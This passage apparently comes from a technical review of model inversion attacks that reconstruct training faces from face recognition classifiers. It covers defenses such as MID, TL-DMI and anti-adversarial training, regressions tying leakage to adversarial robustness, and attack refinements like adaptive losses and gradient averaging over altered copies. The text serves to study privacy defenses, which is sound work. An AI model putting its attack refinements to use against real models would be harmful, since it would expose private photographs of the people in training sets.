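- Bilateral Dependency Optimization (BiDO) penalizes statistical dependence between the image and the internal features, and rewards dependence between those features and the label.
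- TL-DMI starts from a network trained on public images and fine-tunes only its later layers on the private photographs, so fewer weights can store private information.

Torp and colleagues trained ResNet-152 and the smaller ResNet-18 on FaceScrub and CelebA, with and without these defenses. They ran the Plug & Play attack on each model and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images. The analysis uses the three small budgets described earlier, because no model had robust accuracy above 0.4% at a budget of 0.031. These are some of the results for ResNet-152.

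| Dataset and model | Accuracy on new photographs | AttAcc@1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, undefended | 95.8% | 88.2% | 12.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| FaceScrub, BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 12.1% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| FaceScrub, MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 0.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| FaceScrub, TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, undefended | 83.8% | 49.7% | 5.0% | 67.5% | 81.8% |
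| CelebA, MID | 80.2% | 47.4% | 13.9% | 54.2% | 57.4% |

In the clearest case, TL-DMI cut leakage on FaceScrub by 69 percentage points, and its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0005 fell from 89.9% to zero. BiDO reduced leakage much less and lost little robustness, and most of that loss is in line with its lower accuracy on unaltered photographs. On CelebA, MID was more robust than the undefended model at the largest of the three budgets and less robust at the other two.

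### The regression

Torp and colleagues tested the pattern across models by fitting a regression to 18 of them. Sixteen are the undefended model and the three defenses, each on two networks and two datasets. The other two are CelebA versions of TL-DMI with five frozen layers instead of six, because freezing six made the classifiers too inaccurate.

Leakage here is AttAcc@1, which lies between zero and one, so the main analysis uses beta regression, a method for outcomes in that range. It treats the leakage of model $j$ as a draw from a beta distribution with mean $\mu_j$, where

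$$\log\frac{\mu_j}{1-\mu_j} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_j + \beta_2 R_j^{0.0025} + \beta_3 R_j^{0.0005} + \beta_4 R_j^{0.00001} .$$

$A_j$ is the model's accuracy on unaltered photographs, and each $R_j$ is its robust accuracy at the budget in the superscript. A positive $\beta_2$, $\beta_3$ or $\beta_4$ means that more robust models leak more when the other terms stay the same. All three were positive and statistically significant. The regression had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.952, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and its predictions differed from the measured leakage by 4.2 percentage points on average.

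Accuracy on unaltered photographs added nothing once the equation included the robust accuracies. That doesn't make it irrelevant, because for most of these models it is almost the same as robust accuracy at 0.00001. For example, the undefended ResNet-152 for FaceScrub scored 95.8% on unaltered test photographs and 96.0% under attack on the validation images.

TL-DMI also strongly influences the result. In single-variable linear regressions on all 18 models, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0005 gives an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.743, compared with 0.425 for ordinary accuracy. Without the six TL-DMI models, robust accuracy at that budget accounts for about 77% of the variance in leakage and ordinary accuracy for about 68%. It is therefore hard to tell whether leakage among the undefended, MID and BiDO models follows robustness or just accuracy.

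The fit was weaker when Torp and colleagues measured leakage with the IF-GMI attack instead of Plug & Play. With IF-GMI, the beta regression had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.837 and the linear regression had an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.628, although the paper's text gives a range of 0.93 to 0.95 for both attacks.

### The price of one point of privacy

Torp and colleagues convert the coefficients into a price, the number of points of robust accuracy that go with a one-point reduction in leakage. At an average leakage of $\bar\mu$, the price is

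$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)} .$$

Average leakage was near one half, so $\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)$ is about 0.25. The tradeoff for the largest budget is therefore $1/(12.827 \times 0.25)$, or about 0.31 points.

| Budget | Coefficient | Robust accuracy lost per point of leakage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 12.827 | 0.31 points | 0.24 to 0.45 |
| 0.0005 | 0.737 | 5.4 points | 2.9 to 58.3 |
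| 0.00001 | 4.390 | 0.91 points | 0.60 to 1.93 |

Each budget's rate, the robust accuracy lost per point of leakage reduction, assumes that robust accuracy at the other two budgets stays the same, which rarely happens. TL-DMI on FaceScrub with ResNet-152 lost 12.2 points of robust accuracy at the largest budget, 89.9 at the middle one and 9.3 at the smallest. Dividing each loss by the rate for that budget gives expected reductions in leakage of about 39, 17 and 10 points. They add up to 66, close to the actual reduction of 69.

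The undefended model had only 12.2 points of robust accuracy to lose at a budget of 0.0025, so the small loss there doesn't show that privacy requires little loss of robustness. Once those points are gone, a defense can't gain any more privacy by lowering robust accuracy at that budget.

### Where the fit is good and where it is poor

The linear version of the regression makes it easier to follow single models. With the constant term set so that the errors average zero, its published coefficients give

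$$\text{leakage} \approx -0.424 - 0.011\,A + 2.299\,R^{0.0025} + 0.211\,R^{0.0005} + 0.795\,R^{0.00001} .$$

For TL-DMI on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, the two larger budgets contribute nothing, and the equation predicts 25.5% leakage, against a measured 19.0%. The two largest errors among the 18 models are for MID on the same data, where the equation predicts 47.9% against a measured 39.1%, and for TL-DMI with five frozen layers on CelebA with ResNet-18, where it predicts 23.5% against a measured 32.4%. These errors of about nine points are modest given that leakage ranges from 8% to 90%.

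The equation predicts leakage of 45.7% for MID on CelebA, close to the measured 47.4%. MID still looks like an exception, because its robust accuracy at 0.0025 is almost three times the undefended model's and it leaks slightly less. Compared with the undefended model, MID's higher robust accuracy at 0.0025 adds 20.5 points to the prediction, while its lower robust accuracy at the two smaller budgets subtracts 2.8 and 19.4 points, so the fit is good because large opposing effects happen to nearly cancel.

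One of those effects may not reflect robustness. MID's robust accuracy on CelebA was 57.4% at a budget of 0.00001 and still 54.2% at a budget fifty times larger, so the size of the perturbation hardly mattered. Each of AutoAttack's four component attacks, run alone at the smallest budget, left MID's accuracy between 72% and 73.3%. An undefended model, by contrast, had nearly the same accuracy under each attack alone as under all four together.

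Random noise would produce this pattern, and bottleneck layers like MID's normally add noise to their output. If a classifier's predictions vary at random, each further attack gives it another chance to make a mistake, and a single mistake counts against it. MID's low score at the smallest budget would then mostly reflect this randomness. This matters for the whole regression because the MID models are the main ones whose robust accuracy at 0.00001 differs much from their ordinary accuracy.

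### Tests of the memorization account

The usual explanation for why these defenses work is that they reduce the model's dependence on its training images. If robustness explains why they work, the usual explanation must be wrong or incomplete. Torp and colleagues ran three experiments to challenge that explanation.

The first used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), the dependence measure that BiDO is designed to lower. The researchers computed it between the images and the output of each of the network's four main groups of layers. For the undefended ResNet-152, the values were between 71.7 and 72.7. They were nearly identical for TL-DMI, which leaked far less, and slightly higher for BiDO, at 73.6 to 73.7. When the researchers retrained BiDO with other settings, the first three values fell to 2.2, 1.3 and 9.3, but leakage was 81.5%, higher than the 78.0% of ordinary BiDO.

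So a defense can reduce leakage without lowering HSIC, and lowering HSIC does not reliably reduce leakage. But HSIC, as estimated here, is a doubtful measure of information. In the retrained model it rose from 9.3 after the third group of layers to 71.8 after the fourth. The fourth group's only input is the third group's output, so its own output can't contain more information about the image. The experiment is stronger evidence against this estimate of dependence, and against BiDO's stated rationale, than against the general idea that leakage requires information about the training data.

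The second experiment was the shuffled-label test described earlier, in which the attack recovered no likenesses from a ResNet-152 that had memorized its training data. The result was the same for ResNet-18, with an embedding distance of 1.251, compared with 0.781 for true labels. Other kinds of attack may still exploit memorization. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) discusses earlier work that reconstructed parts of a training set under certain conditions, and such methods could expose memorized photographs even when their labels are shuffled.

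The third experiment removed most of each photograph before training. Torp and colleagues put a layer with one weight per pixel in front of the network and penalized these weights until most reached zero. They then blacked out the zero-weight pixels in every photograph and trained a new network on what remained. For ResNet-152, this removed 97.8% of the pixels.

| FaceScrub model | Pixels deleted | Accuracy on new photographs | AttAcc@1, Plug & Play | AttAcc@1, IF-GMI |
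|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, stopped early | 0% | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-152, masked | 97.8% | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | 0% | 89.0% | 62.0% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, masked | 97.2% | 89.2% | 54.6% | 79.7% |

The masked models leaked only slightly less than early-stopped models of similar accuracy, although the difference reached ten points for ResNet-18 under IF-GMI. Under some theoretical guarantees, the deleted pixels would still count as perfectly private. Those guarantees cover only unbiased estimates, which cannot use outside knowledge, but the attack's image prior is outside knowledge about faces.

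The number of deleted pixels exaggerates how much information the network lost. The mask for ResNet-152 kept about 1,100 of 50,176 pixels, and the procedure chose them because they helped to identify people. A 33 by 33 thumbnail has about as many pixels and can show a good deal of a face. The experiment shows that an attacker can fill in pixels the model never received, but leakage could still depend on the pixels that the mask kept.

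The three experiments make it hard to argue that leakage simply rises with memorization or with HSIC. They do not test the robustness account, because none of them varies robustness and measures the effect on leakage.

### Predictions for other defenses

Torp and colleagues did not expect their equation to hold for defenses that protect a model by disrupting the attacker's gradients, and in their data it didn't fit those well. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues took up these defenses along with other training methods. They collected 32 models that had played no part in the fitting, made with eight training methods on two networks and two datasets. Five of the methods are privacy defenses:

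- NegLS trains the model to be overconfident, which weakens the gradients that an attack follows.
- RoLSS removes the skip connection in the last stage of the network.
- RoLSS-SSF only weakens that connection.
- Trap-MID plants artificial trigger patterns, so that an attack finds these instead of a face.
- MIDRE erases random parts of the training photographs.

The others are two strengths of adversarial training and MixUp, a common method that trains on blends of two images and their labels.

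With the published coefficients, the pseudo-$R^2$ fell from 0.952 to 0.317, and the typical error (root mean square) rose from 5 to 34 percentage points. The adversarially trained models contributed much of the error. At a budget of 0.0025, the original models had robust accuracies of at most 19.4%, whereas the adversarially trained models reached 63% to 89%. Extrapolated that far, the equation predicts that the adversarially trained models leak almost completely, but they did not under the standard evaluator.

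Smith and colleagues next refitted the equation to 16 models, again undefended or with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, but with DenseNet-169 in place of ResNet-18. They did this four times, once for each combination of attack (published or adaptive) and evaluator (standard or adversarially trained), and each time predicted the 32 held-out models.

| Attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-$R^2$, 16 fitted models | Pseudo-$R^2$, 32 held-out models | Typical error, held-out models |
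|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published settings | Standard | 0.818 | 0.598 | 28.1 points |
| Adaptive | Standard | 0.736 | 0.655 | 20.5 points |
| Published settings | Robust | 0.730 | 0.701 | 16.4 points |
| Adaptive | Robust | 0.672 | 0.740 | 15.6 points |

Refitting the equation with the same attack and evaluator as before raised the value from 0.317 to 0.598, so better measurement does not account for the whole rise to 0.740.

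The pseudo-$R^2$ can also be high for held-out models even when the predictions are far off. A stricter test is whether the equation predicts leakage better than guessing the group's average for every model. In the first row of the table, the equation's typical error is 28.1 points, while guessing the average would miss by about 19. In the last row, the equation's typical error is 15.6 points, compared with about 26 for guessing. By this test, robustness had no predictive value for the new models under the usual measurements but substantial value under the improved ones.

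The robust evaluator improved the predictions more than the adaptive attack did. Its effect is largest on the adversarially trained models, eight of the 32, whose scores it raises toward the equation's predictions. If those scores are too high because the evaluator shares features with these models, part of the improvement is an artifact.

The fit to the 16 original models got worse as the held-out fit improved. The typical error for the original models stayed at about 9 points throughout, so the equation did not become less precise. The fit probably got worse because the adaptive attack narrowed the differences in leakage between these models, leaving less variation to explain. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, for example, the gap between the undefended model and TL-DMI shrank from 67 points to 51.

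A more serious problem is that the coefficients changed.

| Term | Original 18 models | Refitted, published attack and standard evaluator | Refitted, adaptive attack and robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | −0.19 | 6.42 | 3.14 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | 12.83 | 3.43 | 4.66 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | 0.74 | 1.61 | 0.43 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 | 4.39 | −1.22 | −1.23 |

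The coefficient for the smallest budget was positive in the original study but is negative in all four refits, so the new data do not reproduce the tradeoff of 0.91 points. In the refit that uses the original attack and evaluator, the tradeoff at 0.0025 would rise from 0.31 points to more than one. That refit also gives ordinary accuracy a large weight, although the original study found that it hardly mattered. Such shifts are typical when predictors are as strongly correlated as accuracies at neighboring budgets are. A regression can then predict fairly well even though its individual coefficients, and the tradeoffs derived from them, mean little.

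### Defenses that seemed to escape the pattern

Some defenses had appeared to protect privacy without a matching drop in robustness. The adaptive attack, which uses a modified loss function and larger steps, removed much of that advantage. The table gives the highest AttAcc@1 that any version of the attack achieved for ResNet-152 under the standard evaluator.

| Model | FaceScrub, published attack | FaceScrub, highest | FaceScrub, robust accuracy at ε = 0.0005 | CelebA, published attack | CelebA, highest |
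|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 85.3% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 77.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 84.1% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 0% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 78.4% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 0% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 85.0% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 74.4% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
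| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% | 72.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% | 78.9% | 25.6% | 66.8% |

The results for NegLS changed most. On FaceScrub it had looked like one of the best defenses, with leakage of 10.5% and robust accuracy close to the undefended model's. The adaptive attack raised its leakage to 69.2% and reduced the embedding distance from 1.217 to 0.796, so the reconstructions were much closer to the real faces. NegLS's designers had tried a different loss and a higher learning rate, but never both together, and so missed the weakness. The refitted equation predicts leakage of about 60% under the published attack and 81% under the adaptive one, so the gap between prediction and measurement shrank from about 49 points to 12.

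Trap-MID's leakage moved the other way, rising from 40.1% to 87.3%. The equation predicts about 66%, much less than for an undefended model, because Trap-MID's robust accuracy was already zero at both larger budgets. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, Trap-MID and TL-DMI have nearly the same robust accuracy at all three budgets, but the adaptive attack reached 87.3% on Trap-MID and 45.9% on TL-DMI. With the robust evaluator, the figures were 65.5% and 33.8%.

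A likely explanation is that a planted trigger is itself a fragile pattern, which AutoAttack can exploit, and adding it does not remove the facial features the model learned. MixUp may be similar, since it has no robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0025 and leaks nearly as much as the undefended model. Similarly, the best classifier in the theory section's worked example used both weak features and a visible one, so it was easy to fool but still revealed the visible feature. A model with low robust accuracy relies on fragile patterns, but it may also rely on recognizable ones.

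On CelebA, some defenses still leaked less than the refitted equation predicts. NegLS with ResNet-152 leaked at most 35.9%, about half as much as the undefended model. It lost some accuracy and robustness, but the equation still predicts about 55%. MIDRE leaked 25.8%, compared with a prediction of about 46%. These defenses might offer some privacy beyond what their robustness predicts, or a better attack might close the gap, as one did for NegLS on FaceScrub. With DenseNet-169, NegLS already leaked 61.1% on CelebA, compared with 67.4% for the undefended model. The low scores of RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF on CelebA are weak evidence of privacy, because those classifiers were only 53.7% and 42.8% accurate.

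The changes that strengthened Plug & Play worked less well on IF-GMI. On FaceScrub, they raised NegLS's leakage under IF-GMI from 8.7% to 53.2%, but they helped the attack only slightly against RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF and weakened it against the other defenses. Against MIDRE, unmodified IF-GMI reached 77.4%, more than any version of Plug & Play. The highest leakage found so far therefore depends on a few attacks, and the ranking of the defenses could change again.

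### How far the correlation can be trusted

There is less evidence than the number of models suggests. The 32 held-out models cover only eight training methods, and every model in the regressions is a convolutional network that recognizes celebrities from one of two datasets. Models that share a dataset or a defense tend to have similar scores, so they are not independent tests. The equation also has four slopes and a constant, which is a lot to estimate from 16 or 18 models.

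Robust accuracy, the main predictor, is unstable. Both studies include an undefended ResNet-152 for FaceScrub, trained in much the same way. At a budget of 0.0025, its robust accuracy was 12.2% in the first study and 5.4% in the second. According to the linear equation, that difference alone should change leakage by about 16 points, but the two models' leakage differed by 6 points.

The budgets also limit what "robust" means here. Digital photographs usually store each color value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, and all three budgets are smaller than one step, so an ordinary image file could not record most of these perturbations. Among models without adversarial training, the regressions therefore compare models that are all extremely fragile, and none of them would withstand a realistic attack at 8/255. The scores may still indicate which features a network uses. The evidence on whether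 greater robustness at practical budgets goes with more leakage has to come from the adversarially trained models, and the choice of evaluator matters most for those models.

Even a stable correlation between robustness and leakage could have other causes. TL-DMI freezes the early layers after training them on public images, which might both make the model less robust and keep it from learning fine facial detail. In that case, making the model more robust in some other way would not necessarily increase leakage.

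Both studies come from the same three researchers at Dartmouth College, and the second reuses many of the models trained for the first. Torp and colleagues presented their study at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. No independent replication or detailed critique of either seems to have appeared, though the second has been public only since October. The code for both is available, so another group could keep the refitted coefficients unchanged and use them to predict leakage for new defenses, other kinds of network and people outside these two datasets.

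## Experiments that change gradients or features on purpose

Two research groups have each manipulated a suspected cause of leakage instead of only measuring correlations. Peng and colleagues trained face recognition models so that their gradients pointed more toward changes an image generator can make. Leakage rose a little, then fell. Torp and colleagues trained models to rely on non-robust features, and leakage almost disappeared.

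### How a generator filters the gradient

With an image prior, the attack adjusts the generator's $k$ inputs, $z$, instead of the image's $d$ pixel values. If each column of the matrix $J$ records how the image changes with one input, the attack's gradient is

$$\nabla_z L = J^\top \nabla_x L .$$

Each entry is the inner product of the image gradient with one column of $J$, so it gives the rate at which the loss changes when the image changes in that particular way. The attack then takes a step of size $\eta$ against this gradient. For a small step, the image changes by

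$$G(z - \eta \nabla_z L) - G(z) \approx -\eta\, J\, \nabla_z L = -\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x L .$$

Multiplying $J$ by any vector gives a combination of $J$'s columns, so the image can move only in directions that the generator can produce. If part of the image gradient is perpendicular to all of those directions, $J^\top$ maps it to zero and it has no effect on the attack.

Suppose a generator has two inputs and produces an image with three pixels. Raising the first input by one unit raises the first pixel by 1, raising the second input by one unit raises the second pixel by 2, and neither input affects the third pixel. If the image gradient is $(1, 1, 10)$, then $\nabla_z L = (1, 2)$, and the image moves against $(1, 4, 0)$. The third pixel's part, which dominated the original gradient, is gone, and the second pixel's part has quadrupled because the generator is more sensitive to the second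 input. Multiplying by $JJ^\top$ therefore both filters and stretches the gradient, whereas an exact projection would give $(1, 1, 0)$. The Plug & Play attack also rescales each entry of $\nabla_z L$ before taking a step, which changes the mixture but still cannot take the image outside the generator's range.

### The alignment score

To measure how much of the gradient points in directions the generator can produce, Peng and colleagues use an exact projection $P$, which they compute from $J$ by singular value decomposition. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection:

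$$\cos\phi = \frac{\|P\,\nabla_x L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|} .$$

A score of 1 means that the generator can follow the whole gradient, and 0 means that it can follow none of it. The squared score is the share of the gradient's squared length that the generator can follow. In the three-pixel example, the score is $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{102} \approx 0.14$, so this share is about 2%.

A random gradient still scores above zero. Its squared length is spread evenly over $d$ dimensions on average, so a share of about $k/d$ falls within the generator's $k$ directions, and the expected score is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. A StyleGAN generator has 512 inputs, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the baseline is $\sqrt{512/150{,}528} \approx 0.058$. For a generator with 100 inputs and color images of 64 by 64 pixels, the baseline is about 0.090. Scores from different setups are therefore not directly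 comparable.

Models with ordinary training scored only slightly above these baselines. The score also stayed low throughout the attack, even as the target model became steadily more confident that the image showed the chosen person.

### Training a model to have aligned gradients

Peng and colleagues hypothesized that models leak more when their gradients are better aligned with the generator's directions. A developer cannot measure this alignment during training because it depends on the attacker's generator and on the images the attack passes through, so Peng and colleagues used the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion as a substitute. The autoencoder compresses a 64 by 64 image into 256 numbers and reconstructs it, and a matrix derived from it gives 256 directions in which each training image can change and stay realistic. With this substitute, the alignment expected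 by chance is $\sqrt{256/12{,}288} \approx 0.144$.

Their training objective subtracts an alignment score from the usual cross-entropy loss, so that a lower total rewards better alignment:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x, y) - \beta\, \frac{\big\|P \sum_i \nabla_x o_i\big\|}{\big\|\sum_i \nabla_x o_i\big\|} .$$

Here $o_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. Scoring each logit's gradient separately would be more direct, but it would need one projection per class instead of one for the summed gradients.

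With this shortcut, the sum of the logit gradients can score well even if the individual gradients don't, because the parts that the generator can't follow may cancel. A network can also change the sum without changing any prediction, by adding the same function to every logit. This wouldn't affect an attack that uses cross-entropy, but it could help one that raises a single logit, like the attack in this experiment. The training probably did more than add a shared function, since the models' accuracy also changed, but a second attack using cross-entropy would have been a useful check.

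The main results are for a face classifier trained on about 2,700 small photographs of 100 people from CelebA. The researchers fine-tuned it with the new objective, saved checkpoints along the way, and attacked each one using a StyleGAN prior.

| Model | Alignment score on training images | Accuracy on new photographs | AttAcc@1 | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% | 1,452 |
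| A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% | 1,414 |
| B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% | 1,408 |
| C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% | 1,614 |

(The distances come from a different network than the FaceNet distances quoted earlier, so the scale differs.)

Between the standard model and model B, the aligned share of the squared gradient rose from about 3% to 11%, but attack accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. Peng and colleagues ran one attack per model, and the versions come from a single fine-tuning run, so a difference this small could be chance. However, the embedding distance also improved.

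The gain may be larger than it looks, because models A and B were also less accurate than the standard model. When Torp and colleagues stopped training a standard face model early, attack accuracy fell by about six points for every point of ordinary accuracy lost. At that rate, attack accuracy should have been about 17 points lower on model B than on the standard model, but it was 3 points higher. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the rate comes from a different dataset and attack.

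At the same rate, the drop between models B and C would be about 12 points, close to the actual 11. Peng and colleagues also attribute the reversal to lost accuracy. If they are right, the last increase in alignment added almost nothing to leakage. A second network, IR152, showed the same rise and fall. The recognizability of gradients in Srinivas and colleagues' robust models also rose and then fell, peaking at a moderate level of robustness.

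In a VGG16 classifier that identifies 1,000 people, alignment stayed roughly constant while ordinary training improved accuracy. Alignment is therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of being a good classifier.

Peng and colleagues did not adversarially train any of the models in this experiment or measure their robust accuracy. Ganz and colleagues had made classifiers more robust by training their gradients toward different targets, either class averages or a diffusion model's directions. The aligned face models may also be more robust, but nobody has reported testing them.

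### Aligning the gradient during the attack

An attacker can also improve alignment without changing the target model. At each step, Peng and colleagues made 50 altered copies of the current image, computed the loss gradient for each, and averaged the results. Averaging tends to cancel the parts of the gradient that vary erratically from copy to copy and keep the consistent parts. The copies differed by random noise in one version of the method and were cropped, flipped or slightly rotated in the other. Both versions raised the alignment score of the Plug & Play attack on a ResNet-18.

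Attack accuracy on FaceScrub also rose, from 81.5% to 83.8% with noise and to 93.8% with the transformations. Across three networks and two datasets, noise added 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points and the transformations added 5.2 to 12.7. Results on small images were mixed, and noise sometimes made the attack less effective.

The target model is the same throughout, so lost accuracy cannot affect this comparison. But the transformations probably do more than improve alignment, because they also screen out fragile patterns by favoring faces that the model still recognizes after cropping. Struppek and colleagues had built a similar check into the final stage of Plug & Play, but Peng and colleagues left that stage out. The noise version is a better test of alignment, and its effect was modest.

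Averaging over noise is similar to randomized smoothing, and Kaur and colleagues found that smoothed classifiers have recognizable gradients. An attacker can therefore average over noise to give a standard model some of the gradient properties of a robust one. If attackers do this routinely, the difference in leakage between standard and robust models should shrink.

### Anti-adversarial training

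Torp and colleagues manipulated the features instead. Their method, anti-adversarial training, minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y')\Big], \qquad y' \neq y .$$

For each training photograph, anti-adversarial training picks a wrong person $y'$ at random and runs a few steps of PGD to find a tiny change that makes the model classify the photograph as $y'$. It then trains the model on both the original photograph with its correct label and the altered one with the label $y'$. This teaches the model to rely on the change instead of the visible face, whereas adversarial training would keep the correct label on the altered photograph and so teach the model to ignore the change.

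The altered photographs resemble the mislabeled images that Ilyas and colleagues used to train a network to classify real images. This procedure, however, uses the model being trained to make new altered photographs at every step. It also keeps the ordinary loss, because Torp and colleagues considered competitive accuracy on faces infeasible with non-robust features alone.

The linear classifier from the theory section makes the reversal exact. Let $m = y\,w \cdot x$ be the margin on an unaltered input. With two classes, the losses are

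$$\text{adversarial: } \ell\big(m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big), \qquad \text{anti-adversarial: } \ell(m) + \lambda\,\ell\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - m\big).$$

Adversarial training penalizes total weight, while the anti-adversarial term rewards it. Both parts of the anti-adversarial loss are low when the margin is well above zero but well below $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which means the classifier is right on unaltered inputs and wrong under attack.

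In the worked example with a budget of 0.6, 100 weak features with a weight of 1 each give an average margin of 30, which the attack can shift by 60, so they meet both conditions. The visible feature gives a margin of 1 when it is right, and the attack can reduce this by only 0.6, so it fails the second condition. Anti-adversarial training would therefore move weight from the visible feature to the weak ones.

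Torp and colleagues trained the main face model, a ResNet-152, with a budget of 0.00015 and three PGD steps. Training was often unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy near the end, so they saved the model whenever its validation accuracy was above a preset level.

### The randomized comparison

Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub, randomly assigning five to $\lambda = 0$ (ordinary training) and five to $\lambda = 0.04$. They then ran the Plug & Play attack on all ten.

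Attack accuracy averaged 84% for ordinary training and 6.5% for anti-adversarial training, an estimated difference of 77.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±2.9 points). The mean embedding distance rose from 0.786 to 1.216, compared with 1.249 for the model with shuffled labels, which contained no likeness to recover. The attack still recovered some information after anti-adversarial training, since 6.5% is more than 30 times the rate for random guessing on this dataset.

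Random assignment and repeated training rule out chance as an explanation, but they don't show which effect of the added term matters, because the term changes the model's features, gradients and robustness together. The usual recipes for anti-adversarial training and undefended models also differ in learning rate and in the rule for saving the model, but these differences are unlikely to account for a 78-point drop.

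Lower accuracy can't explain the anti-adversarial model's low leakage either. In the main experiments, that model labeled 93.9% of new photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for the undefended one. The early-stopped standard model was less accurate than both but leaked more than ten times as much as the anti-adversarial one.

The defense made the model less robust. Robust accuracy fell from 89.9% to zero at a perturbation budget of 0.0005, and from 96.0% to 11.9% at 0.00001. Misleading gradients cannot explain the fragility, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the defended model's accuracy to 10.1% at a budget of 0.0025, compared with 89.4% for the undefended model.

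### Changing the weight

If leakage depends on how much a model relies on non-robust features, each increase in $\lambda$ should reduce leakage. Torp and colleagues tested five values of $\lambda$, keeping the other settings fixed.

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy on new photographs | AttAcc@1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 9.9% | 30.7% |
| 0.04 | 93.9% | 5.8% | 11.9% |
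| 0.06 | 93.1% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 0.10 | 92.1% | 6.4% | 14.6% |
| 0.15 | 89.9% | 7.1% | 3.6% |

Almost all of the effect appeared at the smallest weight. Above 0.04, leakage stayed between about 5% and 7%, and higher weights mostly reduced accuracy. Torp and colleagues describe the loss of robustness as tunable, but the weights they tested leave little room for tuning. At larger budgets, robust accuracy was zero for all five models. Testing weights between 0 and 0.01, where leakage drops from more than 80% to 10%, would be more informative because it would show whether leakage and robustness fall together or one falls first.

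### Stronger attacks on anti-adversarial models

The protection extended to a second network and dataset, but it was weaker against IF-GMI, the attack that also adjusts the generator's intermediate layers. Each pair of figures in the table lists the undefended model first and the anti-adversarial model second.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy on new photographs | AttAcc@1, Plug & Play | AttAcc@1, IF-GMI |
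|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 95.8%, 93.9% | 88.2%, 5.8% | 98.7%, 8.4% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 83.8%, 81.9% | 49.7%, 4.9% | 79.3%, 18.8% |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub | 94.7%, 93.3% | 89.0%, 5.8% | 98.3%, 12.4% |
| DenseNet-169, CelebA | 85.6%, 83.6% | 50.3%, 8.6% | 82.0%, 38.9% |

With DenseNet-169 on CelebA, IF-GMI still succeeded on 38.9% of its reconstructions, so that model still had some recognizable information. IF-GMI adjusts the generator's intermediate layers, which lets the generator produce more kinds of change, so it may pass on parts of the gradient that Plug & Play filters out.

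Anti-adversarial training resisted Smith and colleagues' adaptive versions of Plug & Play well. The highest attack accuracy stayed at 5.8% on FaceScrub with ResNet-152 and rose from 4.9% to 5.5% on CelebA. The same attacks tripled TL-DMI's leakage in the FaceScrub setting. Using the robust evaluator also made little difference, giving 4.2% on FaceScrub and 5.9% on CelebA for the published attack. Smith and colleagues still consider the method a research tool, not a practical defense, because it deliberately reduces robustness.

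Those adaptive attacks changed only the loss and the step size. A more natural attack on these models would average the gradient over altered copies, as Peng and colleagues do. The noise they add is hundreds of times larger than the changes used in anti-adversarial training, so averaging might cancel much of the model's response to fine patterns and reveal any visible features it still uses. With transformed copies, the method raised attack accuracy against TL-DMI, another defense that makes models fragile, from 25.1% to 47.8%. Neither group reports trying it on an anti-adversarial model, so it's unclear whether these models have mostly stopped using visible features or still use them but respond more strongly to invisible ones.

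### Alignment as a predictor of leakage

Smith and colleagues measured the alignment score for all their target models during the published Plug & Play attack. These are the ranges across both networks and datasets.

| Training | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Adversarial, both strengths | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| Ordinary, undefended | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| TL-DMI | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Anti-adversarial | 0.02 to 0.03 |

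The measurements show that adversarial training aligns gradients with a generator's directions, which Peng and colleagues had not shown. Anti-adversarial training reduces this alignment, and its scores are lower than a random gradient's at the image size for which Peng and colleagues give a baseline of 0.058. This is plausible because generators mostly produce smooth changes, while a fragile model responds mostly to fine speckle.

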